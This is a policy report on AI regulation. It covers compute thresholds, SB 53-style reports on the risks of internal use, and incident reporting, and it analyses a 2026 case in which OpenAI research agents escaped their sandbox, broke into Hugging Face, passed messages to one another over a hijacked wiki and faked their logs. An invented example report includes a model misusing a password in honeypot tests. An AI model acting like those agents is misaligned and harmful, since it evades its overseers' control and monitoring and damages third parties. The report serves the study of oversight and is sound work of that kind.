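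A developer may continue reinforcement learning for as long as it helps, and pass the reporting threshold well after first estimating its training compute. Under the EU guidelines, developers should therefore keep monitoring their total compute. Reinforcement learning also needs fewer updates between machines, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, so a company can spread it over several sites more easily. A rule about clusters in a single data center, like the one in the 2023 order, could fail to cover training spread out in this way.

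Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by the 400-billion-parameter model from the table. Training the small model takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Generating the trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 more, which the developer must count if the data is private. But the Commission excludes the 3.6 × 10^25 operations that trained the large model. The counted total is therefore 3.5 × 10^24, about a third of the EU threshold, even though the small model may have gained much of the large one's skill.

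This does little harm if the large model is also on sale in Europe, because its developer has to notify the Commission about it. The outcome is less clear if the company keeps the large model internal and uses it only to train smaller ones. The Commission might count this use as a process essential for providing a product, but the FAQ doesn't cover this case.

A developer can also make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, such as by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that relies on repeated attempts and longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, but a reduction of that size would put the model below both thresholds. The paper finds that no existing regime imposes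 a duty based on computation at run time.

One remedy, from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, is to use a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time computation. A regulator would have to choose the weights. It would also need a figure for run-time computation, which users can change by buying more or less after the developer has filed its notice.

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability is falling, which affects every fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the fast end, the same drop would take less than seven months. The paper adds that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to reach a given capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*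 (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Legislators anticipated some of this. The Commission can change the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). But lowering a threshold means regulating more companies, including many whose models are no longer near the frontier.

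Hooker's objection is strongest for models that match capabilities others have already achieved. The first model to reach a new level of capability is likely to come from a company with one of the largest training budgets, so its training run should be well above the reporting threshold. Later developers can reach the same level with less compute and may stay below the threshold, but by then officials have had a chance to learn that the capability exists. The threshold would fail more seriously if a company discovered a much more efficient way to train models and kept it secret.

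### Revenue, cost and capability as triggers

A revenue test is easy to check and spares small companies the paperwork. SB 53 combines one with a compute threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, and excluded models below the compute threshold. At first the combination covered only three models, according to an undated count in the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

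A revenue test is badly suited to internal use. A company that is funded by investors and doesn't release its best model may have almost no revenue. It could train a model with well over 10^26 operations and still avoid SB 53's heavier duties, which include reporting on the risks of internal use.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the cost of training instead. According to another California Assembly analysis, it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, at average cloud prices. The largest model in the table needs about 67 million chip-hours. The bill would have covered this model at $2 an hour, when the run would cost $135 million, but not at $1.40 an hour, when it would cost $94 million, even though the model would be equally dangerous.

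Measured capability is much closer than compute to what governments want to know. A rule could require a report whenever a model passes a particular test of breaking into networks, however little compute was used to train it. The AI Act already lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the model has to be tested first, and before release the developer usually does the testing. Weak elicitation could keep a dangerous model's score below the reporting threshold, and a company that didn't want to report would have a reason to test less thoroughly. Compute gives officials an earlier and more objective signal, though it also captures some harmless models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that neither measure can replace the other, and uses compute to identify the models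 that deserve scrutiny and measured capability as a main trigger for additional safety measures.

Hastings-Woodhouse would use several triggers together. Technical staff would report at regular intervals (every quarter, for example), whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations, so this trigger could remain useful as models need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Companies already used something similar for their own tests in 2025, when OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse designed the scheme for a project under direct government control. To apply it to a private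 company, a regulator would need access to the company's research records to check how much its training methods had improved.

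## Regular reports on the risks of internal use

Officials can learn from a notice about training compute that a large model is coming, but they need reports on internal use to find out how the company uses it before release. California was the first state to require these reports. Since January 1, 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models (quoted from AGORA's copy of the law). New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same requirement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the EU, companies that signed a voluntary code send the AI Office some similar information.

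### What each law requires

All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

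The wording on cyberattacks covers a model that breaks into a power company's network by itself if the damage is large enough, but it may not cover a model that a mediocre hacker directs through each step of the same attack. A company could therefore leave attacks directed by a person out of its assessment, and so out of its summary.

| Law or code | In force | Who receives the report | How often | Maximum penalty |
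|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
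| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 1, 2027 | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Since August 2025, for companies that signed it | The EU AI Office | With the report on each model, and at least every six months for the most capable models on the market | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

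New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed in July, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports. Both states copied most of California's text but gave their agencies more control over the reporting schedule. A Californian developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling Cal OES in writing. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires New York's office to agree to the change, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar condition. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by making rules, and it can pass the summaries to other agencies.

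An analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier, stricter version of SB 53 that required developers to publish their assessments of the risks of internal use. Late amendments replaced publication with a confidential summary and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. For the smallest company that the duty covers, with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

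The European code requires more detail, but it is less clear that it applies to internal models. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the code's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. Signatories must describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. They must also describe their security measures and justify accepting the risks that remain. However, the AI Act isn't explicit about whether its duties extend to internal use, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may be exempt from both these reports and the EU's compute notices. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine makers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

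### If a company makes no assessment

SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", but the sentence containing those words doesn't require the company to carry out an assessment. Read alone, that sentence would let a company skip the summary for any quarter in which it did no assessment.

Another part of the law narrows this gap. Every large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover how the company assesses the risks of internal use, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". If a company skips an assessment it promised in its framework, it has violated the framework, and the maximum penalty is the same as for failing to send a summary.

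But the company decides what to promise. Maheshwari and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for these plans. A framework could call for an assessment once a year, only after a model passes some test of capability, or only when use becomes "extensive", a term the law doesn't define. A company with such a framework could use a new model for weeks without having to send Cal OES anything. On the wording alone, a company that makes no assessment probably doesn't have to send a summary, though it may have broken the separate duty to follow its framework.

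It can also be unclear what counts as an assessment. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview is a borderline case. Anthropic had to give Cal OES a summary of the review if it was an assessment of catastrophic risk, but perhaps not if it was a narrower check for damage well below $1 billion.

A company with no new assessment to summarize doesn't have to tell Cal OES so, and an official who receives nothing can't tell whether the company had nothing to send or is ignoring the law. A short statement each quarter, saying that the company made no assessment and why, would solve this problem with little extra work. New York's office could require such a statement under its power to make rules, but SB 53 lets Cal OES make rules only about which federal standards can stand in for the state's incident reporting.

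A duty that depends on what an assessment finds can also give a company a reason not to investigate. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from METR that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Confidential summaries should discourage them less than public ones, but a company may still prefer not to give a regulator bad news in writing.

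The gap is probably small for the best-known developers as long as they keep their current policies. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to risk reports covering internal models that may be riskier than its public ones. OpenAI's framework applies to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The gap will be wider in Illinois during 2027 because developers there don't need a framework until January 2028.

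### What a useful report contains

None of the state laws lists what a summary must contain. Cal OES's page about SB 53 repeats the sentence from the law and links to the portal but doesn't provide a template. Two papers from 2026 suggest what companies could write.

Maheshwari and colleagues' guide, written for the think tank IAPS, is mostly about evidence. They want each company to make a safety case, a structured argument that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The argument has to address both a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each danger, the company considers means, motive and opportunity.

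"Means" refers to the abilities needed to do harm. A company would report its model's test results for hacking and AI research, and explain whether the model can tell when it is being tested or hide its reasoning. For employees, the important question is how much more the internal model could help them do harm than public models could.

Evidence about a model's motives can come from "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like an unwatched chance to break the rules. Evidence about employees' motives includes background checks and past security violations. Opportunity depends on permissions and monitoring, so a company would report which systems the model can change, how many people can use versions with fewer safeguards, and how often its monitors catch bad behavior that testers have planted.

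The guide warns that arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm are the most likely to fail over time, because models keep improving. This makes changes between reports especially informative. Suppose a company argues in January that its model can't break into a defended network, and in April argues instead that its monitors would catch the model trying. Officials can infer that the model can probably now break in, even if the company never says so.

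Maheshwari and colleagues also want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. Otherwise a regulator can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Details about defenses against insiders should go in a confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use them to get around those defenses.

Their timetable is much faster than the law's. A company would report within 14 days when a new model, or a new way of using one, undermined its previous safety case. Quarterly reports would cover smaller changes that add up. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos by about March 10, 2026, two weeks after internal use began and four weeks before the public announcement. With quarterly summaries alone, a company that starts using a model just after sending one can wait almost three months before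 sending the next. Mythos was in internal use for about half that time before its announcement.

Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They would have companies answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If a company can answer only some of them, they would give priority to these four:

- What worrying behavior does the company monitor for, and what does it plan to do if it finds some?
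- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The question about capabilities is the most useful for a government looking for hidden dangers, because the answer should reveal a sudden improvement in hacking. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal models a company is running and how long each has been in use, but gave those questions lower priority. That is a reasonable choice for judging whether a company works safely. But the answers would be among the most valuable facts in the report for finding out which models exist, and a company could supply them in a few lines.

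The papers also differ on which models the reports should cover. Maheshwari and colleagues include only systems that pose a higher risk than anything the company has released. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, even if the public can use it too. The narrower scope is enough for finding unknown capabilities and keeps reports short. The wider one is better for detecting sabotage, because a public model with access to the training code could tamper with its successor.

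### An example

The shortened report below follows the IAPS guide. A company, Larkmoor, sent it two weeks after staff began using its model, Heron. The company, the model and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the report | What Larkmoor writes |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron is more capable than our best public model, Egret. Staff began using it on March 15. We have not set a release date. |
| Users | 640 employees can use Heron with its safeguards on. Twelve testers can use a helpful-only version, which complies with any request. Six engineers can copy the model, and each copy needs a second person's approval. |
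| Tasks | Heron writes research code, looks for flaws in our own software and produces training data for our next model. It has worked through 20,000 sessions so far, the longest lasting nine hours without human direction. |
| Access | Heron can read most of our code and run commands on isolated machines. It cannot browse the internet. Human experts review 82% of its changes to our training code, and another model reviews the rest. |
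| Cyber tests | With safeguards off and 50 attempts at each task, Heron exploited 31 of 40 known flaws, against 12 for Egret. It took over a simulated company network in 4 of 10 runs. Egret never did. |
| Behavior tests | In 9 of 500 honeypot runs, Heron used a password that it had no permission to use. |
| Safeguards | A monitoring model reads every session. It caught 88 of 100 violations that our staff planted, and raised a false alarm in about 1 of every 200 ordinary sessions. |
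| Incidents | During one session, Heron tried to contact an outside server. Our network blocked the attempt. |
| Remaining risk | A tester with the helpful-only version could attack other companies much faster than with any public model. We accept this risk because only twelve people have that version and we log everything they do with it. |
| Best argument against our conclusion | Our own staff wrote the planted violations. Heron may be better at hiding violations than they are. |
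| Next report | In three months, or within 14 days of Heron gaining internet access or a new version doing clearly better on the cyber tests. |

The main news for officials is that Larkmoor has a model that can sometimes take over a whole simulated network in the cyber tests, which Larkmoor's best public model, Egret, never did. The report also gives the number of attempts, so officials can judge how hard the testers tried. They would still need to know how well the simulated network was defended. Under the guide, Larkmoor would explain this in a technical annex.

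Officials could also use the figures to question the company's confidence in its monitoring. If Heron broke the rules in ordinary work as often as in the honeypot runs, 20,000 sessions would include about 360 violations, and a monitor that misses 12% of them would miss about 43. The true number is probably much lower, because testers design honeypots to be tempting. But officials could reasonably ask whether Larkmoor had searched its logs for violations that the monitor missed. They could also ask who reads the roughly 100 false alarms.

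Larkmoor could probably satisfy SB 53 with far less. It might write that it had assessed its internal models, judged the catastrophic risk to be low because of its monitoring and access controls, and would assess them again next quarter. This summary could be accurate, but Cal OES would learn nothing from it about the simulated network. Larkmoor might even leave out the risk from its twelve testers, arguing that a person directing an attack counts as meaningful human oversight.

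### What is known about compliance

Outsiders know very little about whether companies send these summaries. On August 10, 2026, the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the break-in at Hugging Face. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law had been in force for more than seven months, long enough for two quarterly summaries. Her remark was about the law as a whole and isn't evidence that any company had broken it, but it suggests that even the chair of the responsible committee could not tell whether companies were complying.

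One reason is confidentiality, as Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know what is in them. From January 2027 it must also publish a yearly report, but the law requires that report to cover only critical safety incidents, so it might not even include the number of summaries received. New York's yearly reports, due from 2028, and those of Illinois, due by 2029, can include other information that the agencies consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. Either state could publish the number of summaries, and the number of companies that sent none, without revealing trade secrets.

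It is also unclear how closely anyone reads the summaries. Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" companies' incident reports, but the law does not require it to review their summaries about internal use. New York and Illinois copied this difference. A company could thus report an alarming test result on time, and the agency could legally file it without reviewing it. Maheshwari and colleagues stress that reporting is only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess what it receives.

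Checking whether a summary is true is even harder. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This objection is especially strong for internal use, because journalists can't see the confidential summaries or the models they describe.

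Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate its risks, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a company's safety claims later turn out to be false. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. These deterrents work only if somebody discovers the truth, and few people can do that for a model that never leaves the company.

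Outside checks are possible when companies cooperate. Charnock and colleagues report that METR got access to the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint risk assessment it published in May 2026. SB 53 doesn't entitle Cal OES to such access. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A regulator who had only read a description of those systems would probably have missed them. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits that will cover the duty to send summaries.

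The most detailed advice for California is in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The report defends the basic design of SB 53. Because companies know the most about their models, the law leaves it to them to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. ARI argues that the law provides too little of this checking. The law's text supports that criticism on internal use, since it gives Cal OES no power to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a summary. *Trust but Verify* also calls on California to strengthen the system of outside evaluation and assessment, and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

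Singer and colleagues argue that early choices, including which companies to cover and how detailed the frameworks should be, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Detailed frameworks could do much to close the "any assessment" gap, because a company has less room to skip an assessment if its framework names the events that require one. They also urge California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much of that research would happen inside companies, so regular reports might give the state its first sign of it. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES.

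## Incident reports and the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

A regular report covers only the risks that a company has chosen to assess, whereas an incident report covers something that has already gone wrong. The company must decide whether the law requires it to report the incident. Incident-reporting rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI had seen early signs eight weeks before it told the public. California's emergency services office later concluded that the state's law hadn't required a report.

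### What the two companies knew, May to July 2026

The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and an internal research prototype, which carried out most of it. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype. Officials who examined only models planned for release would have missed it.

OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, which worked on tasks by themselves using software tools. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

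| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission. | An OpenAI team noticed some of this at around that time. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research network. | OpenAI's responders traced it to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
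| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. | OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of the service. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. | OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in. | The public knew that an AI system was responsible, but not whose. |
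| July 19 | OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. | OpenAI, which did not yet see a link to Hugging Face. |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved. | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI published a statement. | Everyone |

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs but did not connect them. When testing resumed on July 7, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents had been passing messages to one another, or understand why that mattered. OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several of them.

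OpenAI finally discovered the break-in through an alert about a separate attack. On July 19, the security tool detected agents attacking OpenAI's own network. The next day, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have taken much longer to learn what its models had done.

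From July 16 to July 20, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not who was running the system. OpenAI knew that its agents had been getting around their restrictions since May. It did not know that they had broken into Hugging Face, and on July 17 it contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A government office with a report about OpenAI's trouble on July 5 and a complaint from Hugging Face could have compared the two. This might have saved only a few days, but a prompt report about the events in May could have reached officials before the break-in began.

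The attack did limited damage. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and got into several of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, which draws on an investigation METR carried out within limits set by OpenAI.

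### Which authorities heard, and when

Hugging Face appears to have been the first to tell an authority. By July 16 it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies it did not name. Its complaint was against an unknown attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that after OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

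OpenAI's contacts with American authorities are harder to date. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the article names no agencies and gives no dates. On July 23, The National (2026) reported that the FBI would not say whether OpenAI had notified it, and that OpenAI and the White House cyber office had not answered the same question.

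The White House did know by about then. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* carried a Reuters report that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed. It is unclear who briefed him and whether they did so before OpenAI's announcement.

Congress was further behind. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. Their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, relies on OpenAI's public statement and press reports. Ten days after the announcement, these lawmakers apparently had little information that wasn't public.

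European regulators may have learned of the break-in slightly before the public did. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the events to the EU AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, though the article is unsigned and therefore weaker evidence. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, so the Commission could have known of their role at most about a day before the public.

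The first known contact with any government about these events was Hugging Face's complaint, seven weeks after the first signs at OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent anything to Cal OES, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also use:

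- **Weights:** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** A catastrophic risk (of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
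- **Deception:** A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unlike the duty to summarize assessments of internal use, the duty to report incidents applies regardless of the developer's revenue. It also covers models that a company never releases, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. California's duty could therefore apply to the research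 prototype if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

The public can report incidents through the same Cal OES portal, but Cal OES doesn't have to review those reports. An outsider also has to know that an AI developer is involved. Hugging Face could have described the attack on July 16 but could not have named OpenAI.

SB 53's 15-day clock starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define that term, so a company that is slow to understand its own alarms can get more time to report. If the events at OpenAI had qualified, and the company discovered the incident on July 20, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, its report would have been due on August 4. If the takeover it found on July 5 already counted, the deadline would have been July 20. Counting from the June 27 alert, the deadline would have been July 12, in the middle of the break-in.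 Counting from May 26, it would have been June 10, a month before the break-in.

Even a report filed on time might contain little detail. The form must cover the date of the event, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Developers may send an amended report when they learn more, but don't have to. OpenAI's voluntary 38-page technical report came 37 days after the company identified its own role.

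### Whether the deception rule covered the break-in

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the break-in under the three state laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so they ruled out every kind of incident except deception. They then went through the deception rule one element at a time.

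Arnold and Llerena thought it possible that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete their developer's test with stolen answers, but this could also be described as using every means available to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena also warned that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions.

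METR reported in August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Falsifying a record is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than leaving an isolated environment is. The rule still requires that the deception serve to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, but a developer monitors its agents partly through their logs. This element now looks easier to satisfy than it did when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

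The law's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that gets around the developer's controls. OpenAI's test was meant to find out whether models could exploit software flaws in an isolated environment. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the event was arguably outside the exception, and OpenAI's later description of the agents' actions as unintended supports them. Press accounts describe a broader exception. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On KQED's reading, a company could avoid reporting almost any escape by showing that it happened during a test of some kind.

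The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena accept that better autonomous hacking makes the possible consequences of agents' actions more serious, but point out that most improvements in AI models do the same. Because the break-in caused no injuries and limited financial harm, they see only a distant connection between it and an event that might kill dozens of people.

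OpenAI's technical report gives some grounds for the opposite view. In it, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization, and says they overcame hardened production systems. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, though on a far smaller scale than the definition requires. But the deception rule requires only increased risk, not actual harm on that scale.

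The disagreement depends largely on the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, which the law doesn't specify. For officials who had never heard of the prototype, the break-in was strong evidence of a greater danger. OpenAI could answer that it was testing the model because it already knew the model was a capable hacker, and that the break-in showed only a failure of containment. It could add that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a later version of the test that used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. That result is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but it is weaker evidence about internal research, which the law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers.

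### California's answer and the vetoed SB 1047

At a State Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in Cal OES's homeland security division, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local's account does not make clear which element he thought was missing. An agency spokesperson later said the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem.

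That is a good reason to leave out ordinary security failures. If an AI company's employee falls for a phishing email and loses customer records, the state learns nothing about AI from a special report. The reason is weaker here because the models themselves carried out the attack, and one of them was unknown outside the company. A rule could cover unauthorized attacks by models without covering every hack of an AI company.

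Lawmakers had considered a wider rule, but amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. A loss-of-control rule that didn't require injury would probably have covered the break-in. The Legislature also gave differing reasons for incident reporting in SB 53's findings. It wrote that reporting lets the state monitor the impacts of AI after deployment, but also that it helps the government respond if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge", which can happen long before deployment and without anyone being hurt.

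Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it offered the state several ways to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it could have started work on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent a loss of control. Newsom's office responded that he had signed SB 53 the year after the veto, and that the law is designed to allow updates as threats change.

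The wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mostly supports Wiener. The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. An incident could be a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the break-in, and neither required deception or injury. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have raised much the same objection about distant risks that Arnold and Llerena raise under SB 53. The break-in was more likely to be reportable under SB 1047 than under SB 53, but Wiener's claim is not certain.

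It is also unclear which models the bill would have covered, because it applied only to models that were both very large and very expensive to train. In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law limited to such models could give the public "a false sense of security". OpenAI hasn't published the prototype's training cost, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the reporting duty would not have depended on the prototype alone.

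### Later disclosures, and OpenAI's request to California

Companies disclosed other incidents around the same time. On July 20, the day before its statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped an isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On July 28, it added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in unrelated tests. Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Mission Local writes that Meta also disclosed unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems, and that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either.

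OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. Over two months, they passed messages to one another there in roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. By then, Reuters had established that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI called the episode a case of misalignment and said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events.

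These cases are poor evidence of how often models escape, because most became public only when a company chose to disclose them. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had none. Meta later made its own disclosure. Voluntary disclosure can also put open companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena note, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

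The White House's framework for testing frontier models includes no process for companies to publicly report real incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Congress has not passed a law defining an AI incident or establishing who should investigate one.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

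Mandatory monitoring would address a weakness in the reporting deadline, which starts only when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI didn't discover its part in this break-in until a week after it ended. But the proposal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, would mainly help companies find out what their models are doing. Unless lawmakers also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect an identical break-in within minutes and still not have to tell the state.

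The request also had a commercial side. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. That possibility is a reason to look closely at the proposal's details, though it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

It is unclear what became of the request. OpenAI made it ten days before the Legislature's two-year session ended, which left lawmakers little time to act. The next session opens on December 7, 2026.

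### The European rules

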